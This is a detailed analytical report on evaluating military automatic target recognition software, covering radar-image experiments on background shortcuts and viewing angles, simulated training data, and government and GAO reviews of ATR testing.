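Shaya repeated the controls on this split and also ran them on SARATR-X, a network first trained to fill in hidden parts of about 180,000 radar images. That training might make it rely more on the vehicle than a network that started from photographs.

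| Test | Input | ConvNeXt-Small | SARATR-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, standard split | Full image | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| MSTAR, standard split | Background only | 73.3% | 79.2% |
| ATRNet-STAR, random split | Full image | 90.8% | 91.3% |
| ATRNet-STAR, random split | Background only | 63.3% | 67.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | Full image | 22.8% | 16.8% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | Background only | 6.9% | 6.0% |
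| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | Target only | 30.8% | 26.1% |

ConvNeXt-Small scored 96.8 percent on held-out images from the scenes it was trained on, but 22.8 percent on images from new scenes. Hiding most of the background raised the score in new scenes to 30.8 percent, which means that the background was causing some of the errors. If a network has learned to associate one kind of sandstone with a certain truck, that association does not help it in a city, and it may name the truck wherever the pavement looks like that sandstone.

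The eight points matter because they reverse the background's effect, but they are a small part of the loss. From old scenes to new, the network lost 74 points on full images, and the target-only network lost 64, from 94.7 to 30.8 percent. Most of the failure therefore has other causes, or comes from the ground that remained visible. Liu and colleagues describe several changes to the vehicle's own image in the harder scenes. Buildings and trees can hide part of a vehicle from the radar, and the echo from a tall object can land on top of the vehicle's. Networks trained on open ground had no such examples in their training data. Because the new scenes are both harder and unfamiliar, the split can't show how well the networks would do on new ground as open as the old.

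SARATR-X didn't solve the problem. It matched the other network on full MSTAR images but scored about six points higher with the vehicle removed, so it had extracted more information from the background, which the usual score didn't show. Shaya suggests that filling in hidden parts of radar images teaches a network a lot about terrain, but did not test the idea. SARATR-X's lower score in new scenes deserves less weight because Liu and colleagues, using different training procedures, found that it scored slightly higher there than another ConvNeXt network, with 19.5 percent against 16.5 percent.

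HDANet had the best result on the official split, 33.6 percent, which fits the same account. It is trained to mark out the vehicle in the image at the same time as it is trained to identify it. Its advantage over the official ConvNeXt was largest in the woodland, where HDANet scored 27.6 percent and ConvNeXt 4.2 percent.

### A usable shortcut and an unrecognizable vehicle

Shaya's network still scored 98.5 percent with only the central square of 64 pixels visible, so these results don't prove that the vehicles in MSTAR were unrecognizable. The ground outside the square was enough for a score of nearly 75 percent by itself, but adding it to the square raised the score by only 0.6 points, to 99.1 percent. Because the two sources of information are largely redundant, we can't subtract one score from another to find how much of the 99.1 percent is due to the vehicle.

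The 98.5 percent figure also needs caution, because the "target only" square is about 60 percent ground. The square measures 64 by 64 pixels, while an MSTAR vehicle measures roughly 40 by 40, according to *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2023). Heiligers and Huizing provide better evidence. They used masks that follow the vehicle's outline and got 97.2 percent from the target alone. That figure still comes from the same individual vehicles at almost the same angle, but it is hard to argue from it that the software needed the surrounding ground.

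A shared background doesn't guarantee a higher score. Dong and colleagues trained two networks on MSTAR chips with varying amounts of background and found that accuracy fell as more of it remained. Perhaps the clutter hurt these networks more than it helped them. Whether background helps, hurts or makes no difference seems to depend on the network's design and training, which is a reason to run the control on each system.

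Networks can also recognise vehicles when the training and test images have different backgrounds, at least on a small scale. *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR* (Belloni, Balleri and colleagues, 2017) describes an alternative to MSTAR, built from scale models in a laboratory because some methods had classified MSTAR vehicles well even with the targets hidden. The set has different backgrounds for training and testing, and a network later scored 92 percent on it. But it has only three vehicle types, so random guessing would score 33 percent, and a laboratory floor is very different from a forest. Shaya reports that when Geng and colleagues replaced the clutter in MSTAR test images, accuracy fell to between 50 and 60 percent. That is a large drop, but the result is still well above chance, so their network must have learned something about the vehicles.

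The experiments show that a classifier can score 99 percent on images from a shared range while depending heavily on the ground, so a high score can't rule out that dependence. They can't show that any particular contractor's software depended on the ground at its test range, because all the networks are academic classifiers rather than fielded systems. Each network receives a chip that already contains one vehicle and chooses a name from a fixed list, which leaves out the detection stage that a military system needs. The developers of a military system may also have had training data from many places.

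Checking a contractor's system in the same way would be harder. Shaya's controls need only two extra training runs per test, but they require access to the training software, which an outside evaluator may not have. The evaluator could still move the vehicles to new ground between the training flights and the test. Another inexpensive check would be to fly over the empty parking spots after the vehicles had left and see whether the software still reported them there.

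## Experiments that change the viewing angle, the vehicles or the weather

A test that moves the vehicles to new ground may still share its vehicles, viewing angle and weather with the training data. Radar researchers have measured the effects of a new angle and of new vehicles fairly well. There is much less evidence on weather, partly because most of the public experiments use radar, while weather affects cameras most.

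### Extended operating conditions

Besides its two-degree standard test, the MSTAR program defined "extended operating conditions", which differ from the training data in specified ways. According to Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, these include depression angles of up to 45 degrees, turned turrets, different equipment, different vehicles of the same type, and vehicles partly hidden from the radar. The conditions suited the program's choice of predictive models, which can adjust to a new situation while the software is running, according to Keydel and colleagues.

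In *MSTAR evaluation methodology*, Ross and Mossing (1999) describe three years of regular independent evaluations, including how the evaluators chose the test conditions. They credit the MSTAR program with developing the idea of "extensibility", or how well performance carries over to conditions outside the training data.

Outside researchers had less data. The commonly used public images show only three vehicle types at 30 and 45 degrees: a howitzer, the BRDM-2 and an anti-aircraft gun. Choosing among three types is easier than choosing among ten, so a given score on this test is less impressive than the same score on the ten-type test. Researchers have also defined the conditions differently, and Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf counted more than 33 kinds of extended test in the MSTAR literature. Some require no new flights. The experimenter adds artificial noise to the ordinary test images,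 covers 10 to 50 percent of the target, or coarsens the resolution from 0.3 to 0.7 meters. This gives good control over one factor, but the images still show the same vehicles on the same grass.

### Fifteen degrees at a time

ATRNet-STAR allows a larger test of geometry because it contains radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle at depression angles of 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. Shaya trained networks on some of these angles and tested them on the rest, in all 14 possible combinations. Each network received 230 images per vehicle type, divided equally among its training angles. This fixed total ensured that any gain from adding angles did not come from extra images.

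The pattern is clearest in the networks trained at a single angle. Shaya held back some images taken at that angle from training, and the figures in italics are for those images.

| Training angle | Tested at 15° | Tested at 30° | Tested at 45° | Tested at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | *88%* | 55% | 41% | 22% |
| 30° | 59% | *88%* | 71% | 30% |
| 45° | 47% | 72% | *89%* | 42% |
| 60° | 30% | 39% | 50% | *83%* |

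Mean accuracy over all 14 combinations was about 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45 degrees. Random guessing would score 2.5 percent.

Shaya puts the loss at 15 to 20 points for every 15 degrees, but this leaves out the largest drop. The single-angle networks averaged 87 percent at their own angle, then fell 29 points over the first 15 degrees, 19 over the next 15, and 13 over the last 15. The 87 percent is probably somewhat too high, since the held-back images came from the same random pool as the training images and could show the same view in another polarization. There are also no measurements between zero and 15 degrees, where a system with a reasonably full library would usually operate and where the standard MSTAR test falls.

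Spreading the same number of training images over more angles didn't help. At a gap of 15 degrees, mean accuracy was 57.9 percent with one training angle, 57.5 with two and 56.3 with three. In tests at 45 degrees, a network trained only at 30 degrees scored 71 percent, but one that divided its images between 15 and 30 degrees scored 64, because it had fewer images from 30 degrees, the angle closer to the test. More angles might help if each came with plenty of images, which Shaya did not test. For a program that pays by the flight hour, though, a fixed number of images seems more realistic.

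The 60-degree view was the hardest to reach from any other angle. Some geometry helps here. A radar places each echo according to its distance from the aircraft. The roof of a vehicle is closer to the aircraft than the ground directly below it, so the roof appears shifted toward the aircraft, an effect known as layover. For a vehicle of height *h* on flat ground and a depression angle *θ*,

shadow length = *h* / tan *θ*, and layover shift = *h* × tan *θ*.

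| Depression angle | Shadow of a vehicle 2.5 m high | Shift of its roof |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 9.3 m | 0.7 m |
| 30° | 4.3 m | 1.4 m |
| 45° | 2.5 m | 2.5 m |
| 60° | 1.4 m | 4.3 m |

Shaya suggests, without having tested it, that shadows, layover and the brightest reflections all change fastest at steep angles. Shadows actually change faster at shallow angles, shrinking by 5 meters between 15 and 30 degrees but by only about 1 meter between 45 and 60. Layover does change fastest at steep angles, so it is more likely than shadows to explain the trouble at 60 degrees.

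Some of the loss may also come from the ground, which looks different from a new angle. In Shaya's earlier experiment, a network identified the vehicle type from the ground alone 63 percent of the time when the training and test angles matched. A background-only run at each new angle would have shown how much of that accuracy remained, but the angle experiment did not include one.

### Vehicles missing from part of the library

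Armies can image their own trucks from any angle, but may have only a few views of a foreign launcher. Shaya simulated this imbalance by withholding all training images at the test angle for ten of the 40 vehicle types. The other 30 types had training images at both the test angle and another angle. Every type had 230 images in total. Shaya repeated the experiment until each type had been among the ten once.

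| Training angle and test angle | Accuracy when no type has images at the test angle | Accuracy on the 10 missing types when the other 30 have them | Accuracy on the other 30 types | Images of missing types that received the name of one of the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° and 45° | 71% | 68.6% | 86% | 26% |
| 15° and 45° | 41% | 28.7% | 81% | 69% |
| 15° and 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 69% | 90% |

At a gap of 45 degrees, adding training images of other vehicles at 60 degrees lowered accuracy on the missing types from 22.4 to 9.0 percent. The likely reason is that no training image showed a missing type at 60 degrees, so in training a steep view always meant that the vehicle was one of the other 30. When the network misidentified a missing type at this angle, it chose one of those 30 98 percent of the time, compared with the 77 percent expected from random wrong answers.

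A buyer who looked only at the average score would miss the problem. In a test with equal numbers of all 40 types, the partial library would raise accuracy at 60 degrees from 22 to about 54 percent. The buyer would conclude that the new images had been worth the money, which is true for 30 types. But the types with few images are likely to be the foreign ones, and the software would now misidentify most of them with high confidence.

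This network had to choose one of the 40 names, whereas a military system might be able to answer "unknown". At the largest gap, accuracy ranged from 2.7 to 13.1 percent across the runs, depending on which vehicles were missing. As a simple safeguard, Shaya proposes that the software compare the aircraft's angle, which is always known, with that of the nearest library image of each candidate type, and refer the image to an analyst if the gap is large.

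### Another tank of the same type

A library that shows T-72s from every angle may still lack a T-72 configured like the one encountered. Dudgeon lists what can differ: hatches and doors can be open or closed; fuel drums, toolboxes, cables and shovels can be attached or not; and trucks can be loaded or empty, with or without a canvas roof. Ten such items, each either present or absent, would give 1,024 versions of one tank, even with the turret in a fixed position.

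The public MSTAR set includes three individual T-72s and three BMP-2s, so researchers can directly measure the effect of changing the vehicle. In *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022) kept only one T-72 and one BMP-2 in the training data, then tested the network on each of the three vehicles of both types in turn. They did not change the data for the other eight types, and they averaged the results over 100 training runs.

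| Vehicle type | Tested on the individual vehicle used in training | Tested on the other two |
|---|---|---|
| T-72 | 93% | 72% |
| BMP-2 | 80% | 68% |

The averages hide large differences between pairs of vehicles. A network trained on the T-72 with serial number S7 recognized number 812 in 84 percent of images, but one trained on number 132 recognized it in only 65 percent. A network trained on one BMP-2 scored 82 percent on the second, slightly better than on the vehicle it was trained on, but only 70 percent on the third. Worrell, Parker and Bryant describe earlier work that also found strong differences between individual vehicles, especially for some types.

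These drops may also be partly due to the ground, since test images of the same T-72 showed the same patch of grass as the training images, while images of another T-72 showed different ground. A cleaner experiment would park the second tank where the first had stood.

An older result is much more encouraging. Novak, Owirka and colleagues (1997), in *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP*, describe a DARPA project meant to let two image analysts and a supervisor do in five minutes what took seven analysts and a supervisor half an hour. They built templates from ten vehicles, including one T-72, one BMP-2 and one American M2, and tested the software on two other vehicles of each of those three types.

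At a resolution of 0.3 meters, the software correctly identified the six new vehicles in 96 percent of their images. It did worst on a T-72 with fuel drums on its rear, which it recognized in 216 of 255 images. It labeled the other 39 "unknown." Another T-72 lacked the side skirts that the tank in the library had, but this made almost no difference.

At 1 meter, the software correctly identified the new vehicles in only 47 percent of images. It recognized the T-72 with fuel drums in 94 of 255 images and gave it another vehicle's name in 123. The Global Hawk drone was expected to search wide areas at 1 meter, and analysts could then ask for a second look at 0.3 meters, so the good result at 0.3 meters applies to the second look. An image-sharpening technique raised the overall score at 1 meter, which also counts two types of vehicle that were not on the target list, from 45 to 73 percent.

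The T-72s and BMP-2s in the two experiments were apparently the same ones, since both sets of images come from MSTAR's 1995 flights in Alabama. It is therefore odd that software from 1997 handled unseen vehicles so much better than a neural network did 25 years later. The network may have had a harder task, because it had to tell a T-72 from a T-62, another Soviet tank, while the only other tank in the 1997 library was the American M1. The template method used in 1997 may also have been better at ignoring small differences. Either way, no single figure for the accuracy lost on unfamiliar vehicles will apply to every system.

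Turning a tank's turret hinders recognition less than one might expect, at least in sharp images. When a T-72's turret turns, many of the strongest reflections stay within a pixel of where they were and keep roughly the same strength. Software that relies on those points has identified real tanks with turned turrets after training only on tanks with the turret facing forward. A method that compares the whole outline doesn't benefit from these stable reflections in the same way.

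### Signatures from a simulator

An army that can't obtain an enemy's tank can calculate what the tank should look like on radar. Engineers build a three-dimensional computer model, assign materials to its surfaces, and simulate the echoes from every angle. This lets them generate thousands of training images without a radar flight. It is still unclear whether software trained on simulated images recognizes real vehicles.

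Early results looked very good. The Air Force's SAMPLE set pairs simulated radar images of ten vehicle types with real ones, and Camus and colleagues report that a network Inkawhich and colleagues trained on the simulated images in 2021 recognized 91 percent of the real ones. But the makers of SAMPLE had modeled the same individual vehicles that the radar had imaged, using notes and photographs from the collection to match their equipment. They had also shifted each real image to line up the vehicle with its simulated counterpart. Nobody could do this in the field, because choosing the matching simulated image requires knowing what the vehicle is.

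Camus and colleagues undid the shifts and added the other individual T-72s and BMP-2s. The best score fell from 91 to 49 percent. It recovered to 66 percent when they moved the simulated vehicles at random during training, so that the network could not rely on their position. Alignment alone evidently had a large effect on the score.

Camus and colleagues had already tested the same methods on their own simulated set of the MSTAR vehicles, built from computer models found on the internet. Some of the models were visibly wrong. The bulldozer was 30 centimeters too long with its blade in the wrong position, and the T-72 lacked its fuel drum. The table compares four training methods on the two sets, with random shifts for the second.

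| Training method | Original SAMPLE test | Internet models, tested on MSTAR |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 64% | 43% |
| Adversarial training | 77% | 54% |
| Label smoothing, noise and dropout | 91% | 31% |
| Mixup, noise and dropout | 90% | 29% |

Adversarial training alters each image slightly in whatever way most increases the network's error. The techniques in the last two rows add randomness or soften the labels to prevent overconfident predictions. These two combinations outperformed plain training by more than 25 points on SAMPLE but did worse than it by more than ten on the less perfect simulations. A developer who had used SAMPLE to choose a method would have picked one of the worst for any vehicle that differed from its computer model. The training results did not reveal this problem, because every method appeared to be learning the simulated images well.

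Camus and colleagues eventually reached 75 percent by combining adversarial training with random changes to the simulated images, including the ground, the noise, the resolution and the vehicle's brightest reflections. They point out that their software recognized 77 percent of T-72s, while the network trained on real images of a different T-72 recognized 72 percent. The comparison somewhat favors the simulated images, because they were used with a larger network and with averaging over several models. Scalian, the company behind the paper, also develops the simulator, and it tested its method on the well-known MSTAR images, so the 75 percent needs the same independent confirmation as any other developer's score.

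The accuracy of the computer models seems to have mattered less than one might expect. Camus and colleagues describe specific errors of shape, size, equipment or position in the models of six of the ten vehicles. Their final method averaged 73 percent on these six and 77 percent on the other four. Its worst result, 48 percent, was on the BRDM-2, for which they mention no error.

### Wet ground, snow and cloud

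The most common extended tests that Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf list do not include a weather condition, perhaps because radar works in almost any weather. Rain or snow can still affect a radar image by changing the strength of the echo from the ground.

An experiment by Camus and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much ground brightness could matter. When the simulated ground was about as bright as the real MSTAR grass, a plainly trained network recognized 43 percent of the real vehicles. With simulated ground that reflected about a third as much power, it recognized 26 percent of the same vehicles. This was the worst result among the brightness levels they tried, and the change was simulated rather than caused by real weather. Still, it suggests that the software may perform poorly in bad weather even if the sensor works well.

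The problem is more direct for thermal cameras. Researchers at the Army Research Laboratory have trained classifiers on thermal images of vehicles taken in favorable conditions and tested them on a second set taken in less favorable ones. This is a much better guide to field use than randomly splitting one set into training and test images. But it doesn't isolate the effect of weather if the second set also has different ground or more clutter around the vehicles. Isolating that effect would require keeping the vehicles and camera in place and taking images as the weather changed.

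The best-known weather figures for a system in use concern Project Maven, the Pentagon program that has applied machine learning to drone and satellite imagery since 2017. Katrina Manson of Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that analysts of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven, and that Maven's figure fell below 30 percent in snow. These percentages don't show the false alarm rate or how many tanks were involved. Snow may also have coincided with other changes, such as a new region or different vehicles, and a program trained on few snow images would have had trouble with the background as well as the tanks.

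### The tanks and the clouds

Discussions of this subject often include a story about a neural network that the US Army trained to find tanks among trees. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus told it in a 1992 article, *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*. In their version, the network worked perfectly, even on photographs that the researchers had held back from training, but failed completely on new photographs of the same woods. Someone then noticed that all the original photographs with tanks dated from a sunny day and all those without tanks from a cloudy one.

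The writer Gwern Branwen found no documented experiment behind any version of the story, which would otherwise show how held-back images from the same shoot fail to reveal a shortcut. The many versions collected in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* disagree about the decade, the place and what the network had learned. In 1964, Laveen Kanal and Neil Randall published work on recognizing tanks in aerial photographs that may have inspired the story, but it does not describe such a failure.

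Branwen also quotes a recollection by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin that may explain how the weather entered the story. Fredkin remembered attending a talk in Los Angeles in about the 1960s on a network that could detect tanks. He pointed out that the picture with tanks was sunny and the one without them was cloudy, so the network might only have learned to tell bright from dim. If Fredkin remembered this correctly, the famous story began with his objection to somebody else's experiment, which people later retold as the experiment's result.

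## Government tests on withheld data

The experiments on public radar images tested academic software, and the experimenters knew the correct answers from the start. Judging a contractor's system requires images that an independent evaluator has withheld from the developers. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *COMPASE*, an overview of its test center of the same name, describes the steps. The center's staff plan the scene, collect the images and record what is in them. They divide the images into a training set and a test set, install the developer's software, check with the developer that it is running properly, and score its output themselves. A company that never handles the test images can't tune its software to them or choose which run counts.

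### Tests on a model landscape

Ratches, Walters and colleagues (1997) reported in *Aided and Automatic Target Recognition Based Upon Sensory Inputs* that Army laboratories had evaluated more than 75 recognition systems since the early 1980s. They held that performance tests need a separate, sequestered set of images. Even in low clutter, the first systems detected no more than 70 percent of targets and were hardly better than chance at telling a tank from a truck or an armored personnel carrier. Their performance fell significantly when the targets or surroundings differed from those in the training data. Later methods detected about 80 percent of targets in low to medium clutter, but still with many false alarms.

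One comparison tested people and software on the same images, again with fairly light clutter. On average, the software detected 69 percent of the targets and the people 68 percent. But the software raised 8.2 false alarms per square degree of the field of view, about 35 times as many as the people. In choosing among eight vehicle types, the people were right 59 percent of the time and the software 29 percent.

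Some of these independent tests were also easy. In 1984 and 1986 the testers used scenes with no clutter because the systems raised so many false alarms. Many images came from a 400-to-1 scale model landscape, where staff had hand-painted the vehicles, rocks and trees to imitate their heat. Ratches and colleagues report that ATR systems performed statistically the same on the model as on matching thermal images of real scenes. Computer-generated scenes were less reliable. According to Ratches (2011), in *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks*, they gave detection rates close to those on real images but very different false alarm rates, perhaps because artificial backgrounds trigger false alarms in different places.

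### The 2005 panel

The Air Force Scientific Advisory Board's 2005 review contains the clearest public summary of withheld-data results for radar. The Secretary of the Air Force and the chief of staff had asked for a quick study, which a panel of seven carried out. The chair, Dougherty, came from the defense contractor Raytheon. Two members came from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, and one each came from the companies SAIC and ISX. The other two were a retired Los Alamos scientist and a consultant. The government advisers included three people from the Air Force Research Laboratory's Sensors Directorate, which develops ATR. Two of them, Lori Westerkamp and Edmund Zelnio, had worked on the 1997 evaluation proposals of Ross and colleagues.

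Over nine days between January and March 2005, the panel heard from 14 organizations, including DARPA, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), an Air Force intelligence unit, and the contractors Raytheon, SAIC, BAE and Northrop Grumman. Raytheon and SAIC thus had people both giving and hearing the briefings. The panel's advice to keep investing in ATR suited the contractors, and its praise for the Air Force laboratory suited the advisers. Its unflattering findings are more credible because few of the people involved stood to gain from them.

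The panel concluded that no "silver bullet" would greatly improve ATR in the near term. The Global Hawk drone could already collect far more imagery than analysts could study, so the Air Force was using only a small fraction of the drone's capacity. Software could not yet take over the screening because, in single radar images with a resolution of 1 meter, its false alarm rate was up to 100 times too high to keep up with one Global Hawk collecting at its full rate. ATR was also not ready for weapons that choose their own targets, although the panel thought it could already guide a missile in its final approach to a target that a person had chosen.

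### Twelve targets and fifteen confusers

Dougherty's appendix summarizes the withheld-data results at a high and a low detection setting. A third party, which Dougherty doesn't name, tested software from several developers on radar images with a resolution of 0.3 meters. The images showed 12 targets and 15 confusers at depression angles of 10, 15 and 25 degrees, against several backgrounds and with some vehicles partly hidden. The set included different individual vehicles and versions of the same type, with doors, hatches and turrets in various positions.

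| Measure | High setting | Low setting |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 90% | 50% |
| False alarms from clutter per km² | about 1 | 0.02 |
| Identification rate | 85% | 95% |
| Non-targets called targets | 50% | 10% |
| Target-sized non-targets called targets | 90% | not given |
| All targets both found and correctly named | 76.5% | 47.5% |

The last row is the product of the detection and identification rates.

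The 85 percent result counts against the suspicion that ATR only ever recognized familiar vehicles on familiar ground. Guessing among 12 types would be right about 8 percent of the time, and the test included many of the variations that critics say contractors leave out. The results were also consistent across developers, so they are unlikely to be due to one company's luck.

Still, Dougherty's account is a half-page summary of someone else's tests. It doesn't give the number of images or a margin of error, and it doesn't break the results down by condition, so the rate for partly hidden vehicles may be much lower. The figures also apply only to sharp images, and Dougherty expected detection to be worse at the 1-meter resolution planned for Global Hawk's wide searches.

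### What the two settings mean for a search

The panel illustrated the burden of false alarms with a hypothetical search covering 4,000 square kilometers an hour. At the high setting, one false alarm per square kilometer means 4,000 an hour, or more than one every second. At the low setting, there are 80 an hour, or one every 45 seconds.

Somebody or something has to check them. One of the panel's models has a single sensor that stops searching while it takes a closer look at each false alarm. If *A* is the area it can search per hour, *F* the number of false alarms per square kilometer and *T* the time in hours for each check, then

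effective search rate = *A* / (1 + *A* × *F* × *T*).

If each check takes one minute, the effective rate is 59 square kilometers an hour at the high setting and about 1,700 at the low one. The low setting misses half the targets it passes over, but it covers 29 times as much ground and so finds about 16 times as many targets per hour. The panel also considered sending a second aircraft to inspect every false alarm from directly overhead. That aircraft would have to fly at 4,000 kilometers an hour at the high setting, over three times the speed of sound, and at about 570 kilometers an hour at the low one.

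The model assumes that targets are rare and that every check gives the right answer, so the real figures would differ, and would probably be worse in a wide search, where the images are usually coarser. But the high setting makes sense when the search area is small. If intelligence has placed a launcher within an area of five square kilometers, the software will raise only about five false alarms, and the commander will care much more about a miss than about those.

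### Vehicles that are not on the list

That calculation counts only false alarms caused by clutter. Confusers are a separate problem and were a worse one in these tests. Evaluators measure it with the confuser rejection rate, which *Definitions and Performance Measures* defines as the percentage of confusers that the software correctly declines to call a target. At the high setting, the software rejected half of all confusers but only 10 percent of those the size of a target.

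Suppose 10 targets are parked among 90 target-sized confusers, such as civilian trucks and allied vehicles. At the high setting, the software will flag 9 of the targets and 81 of the confusers as targets, so 10 percent of its flags will be right. Picking vehicles at random would be equally accurate, because the software flags targets and confusers at the same rate, 90 percent. An analyst would also see each of the 81 confusers labeled as a specific type of target.

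At the low setting, the software would declare 5 targets and, at the overall rate of 10 percent, 9 confusers, so about 36 percent of its declarations would be right. That figure is probably too high, because the 10 percent rate applies to non-targets of all sizes and the larger ones are harder to reject.

The overall rate of 50 percent at the high setting depends heavily on which confusers the testers chose. If all 15 appeared equally often, at most eight were target-sized, because nine alone would have pushed the rate to 54 percent. Adding a few more small cars would have lowered the rate for the same software. An easy mix can therefore improve the results of a test on withheld data, as it can those of a contractor demonstration.

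The harm confusers do depends on where the software is used. In a desert where nearly every large vehicle belongs to the enemy, software that can't reject trucks will rarely encounter one. In a square kilometer of town with 50 target-sized civilian vehicles, it would wrongly declare about 45 of them to be targets, compared with one false declaration from clutter. Dougherty took the result as a warning against using the software autonomously, particularly near civilians or friendly forces.

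As a remedy, Dougherty proposed training the software on non-targets as well. That should help, but it makes the next test harder to design, because the evaluator will need confusers that were not among the training examples. A vehicle's role can also change between tests. The truck and the bulldozer in the MSTAR images count as targets in the standard academic test, but the software has to reject them as confusers in the practice missions that Wise and colleagues built from the same images.

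### The production sensor and the missing certifier

Dougherty doesn't name the program whose image library worked less well with its production sensor, or give the size of the loss, so the case shows little more than that such a loss can happen. The panel complained that programs did not always recognize that a library needs updating, or budget for it. It wanted the Air Force to collect images continuously, rather than in bursts tied to the test of one sensor.

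A test on withheld images would have missed this problem if the images had come from the development sensor. To catch it, the evaluator would have had to repeat the test with the production sensor, and someone would have needed the authority to insist on that.

The independent certifier that the panel recommended could have had that authority. The panel wanted it to cover both fully automatic systems and those that assist an analyst, and thought developers' enthusiasm most needed checking where a sensor was new or only proposed. The model was the Central Inertial Guidance Test Facility at Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico, which applied common criteria to competing navigation systems. The comparison is imperfect because an inertial system measures its own motion, so its errors depend little on the scenery below, while an ATR certificate would be valid only for certain targets, sensors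 and kinds of terrain.

There seems to be no public record of the Air Force creating this body. The COMPASE Center comes closest, but it predates the recommendation and has supported more than 50 programs since 1999. The Air Force Research Laboratory describes the center's work as independent assessment and feedback to developers, and does not mention a power to stop a purchase. The center is independent of the contractors, but it belongs to the same directorate that develops ATR for the Air Force. The panel called the laboratory's evaluation work "a good step" but still asked for a certifier.

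Later assessments suggest that the gap remained. Bassham, Bauer and Miller wrote in *Automatic Target Recognition System Evaluation Using Decision Analysis Techniques* (2006) that existing evaluation methods did not necessarily ensure that the better system reached the user. Federal News Network reported that the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) found that the Air Force still lacked the processes and infrastructure to test AI anywhere near as rigorously as its other weapons.

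In September 2024, NGA, the agency that analyzes satellite and aerial imagery for the government, announced a pilot to accredit AI models for this work (NGA, 2024). The pilot is a partial counterpart to government tests on withheld data. Accreditation evaluates the methodology and robustness of a program's development and test procedures, which is closer to auditing a developer's tests than to repeating them. By 2026 the agency was inviting companies to submit computer vision models for a 90-day validation, according to isstracker.pl's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*, and an accredited model could help a firm compete for contracts.

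### The face recognition vendor tests

Face recognition has had something like the panel's test center since 2000. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run a series of tests on software that companies submit. In the 2006 round, NIST supplied both the withheld photographs and the computing environment, and 22 organizations from ten countries took part. NIST also reports the rate of missed matches alongside the rate of wrong matches. With wrong matches held to one in 1,000, the share of genuine matches that the best software missed fell from 79 percent in 1993 to 1 percent in 2006, partly because the photographs had improved.

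Scores from independent tests still did not carry over to other kinds of images. By 2020 the best face recognition software missed 0.03 percent of genuine matches on high-quality visa photographs, with wrong matches held to one in 10,000. In a 2017 NIST challenge that used photographs of people who were not posing, the best entry missed 22 percent at the looser limit of one in 1,000. A border agency can rely on the first figure because it will use the software on visa photographs, but an army has no images from its next war on which to test target recognition software.

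Target recognition also lacks public scores. Ratches reports that only a few defense laboratories routinely score ATR software and that ATR was reliable enough for only a few military situations. The second claim is hard to support without citing classified literature. ATRWG, a government and industry working group, aims to establish uniform evaluation criteria, but these would not let outsiders see the scores.

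### What withheld data cannot cure

Withholding images from developers does not make them different from the training images. If an evaluator withholds a random third of the images from one range, that third will show the same vehicles on the same grass. Shaya's networks scored far higher on held-out images of familiar scenes than on images of new scenes, although they had been trained on neither.

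Air Force evaluators did not always regard this as a problem. When Wise and colleagues divided the MSTAR images into practice missions, they ignored whether each image came from the Alabama or the Florida collection because they assumed the difference was not significant. The background-only experiments have since made that assumption doubtful. The practice missions were a public exercise, so they don't show how the evaluators in the 2005 review divided their data. Dougherty mentions "multiple backgrounds" but doesn't say whether the same backgrounds were in the training set. If they were, the 85 percent identification rate may overstate performance on new ground.

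Withholding a separate collection would avoid the problem, but it requires more flight hours, and developers may object that they had no chance to prepare. Ratches calls the choice of representative conditions "a major bone of contention" between government evaluators and industry.

Withheld images also become less useful as a test with repeated use, because developers learn something about the test from each score. Ratches describes years of "constant test-fix-test cycles" in the development of ATR. The Army's model landscape let evaluators show the same scenes to new systems year after year and measure progress over a decade, but companies that returned for another test could also learn what sort of scene to expect.

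Even newly collected test data can include only the targets that someone thought of. Dougherty's panel observed that high-value targets had once been large military vehicles in fields and forests, but by 2005 included pickup trucks and individual people in crowded cities. Most ATR software had been developed for and tested on vehicles and air defense weapons. Tests on unseen tank images could not have shown the Air Force how well that software would find a man in a pickup.

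## Reviews of Assault Breaker, Aquila, Comanche and Longbow

A test on withheld images evaluates only the software. Finding a target in war also requires an aircraft in the right place, a sensor that works in that day's weather and a crew that knows where to look. Reviews of complete weapons programs cover these too. They rarely include a false alarm rate, but they are often the best public evidence when detailed results are secret. Government reviewers examined four American programs this way, and only one of them, Longbow Apache, entered service.

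### Assault Breaker and its benign conditions

In 1978 DARPA set out to develop a way to destroy columns of Warsaw Pact tanks far behind the front without sending pilots over them. An airborne radar would find moving vehicles, and a commander on the ground would choose a group to attack. A missile would fly to the spot, with course corrections from the radar, and release submunitions. Each submunition would then use its own heat or radar sensor, called a seeker, to find a vehicle and steer toward it without anyone confirming the target.

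GAO's *Decisions To Be Made In Charting Future Of DOD's Assault Breaker* (1981) counted 11 steps in this sequence, all of which had to succeed. If each step worked 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence would work 57 percent of the time. At 90 percent per step, that falls to 31 percent. These rates are invented, but they show why separate tests of the radar, the missile and the submunitions could all go well and still leave the concept in doubt.

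The auditors wrote while DARPA's demonstration was still under way, so they mostly reviewed plans and early results from individual components. The plans left out several things the weapon would have to do in a war. The radar could not tell armored vehicles from less valuable ones, and DARPA did not intend to test for this ability. An Army and Air Force working group had concluded in June 1980 that this gap could jeopardize the whole concept. The demonstration would only simulate command, control and communications. The design of the submunition dispenser depended on enemy armor traveling in certain groupings, but the Defense Intelligence Agency had not confirmed that it would.

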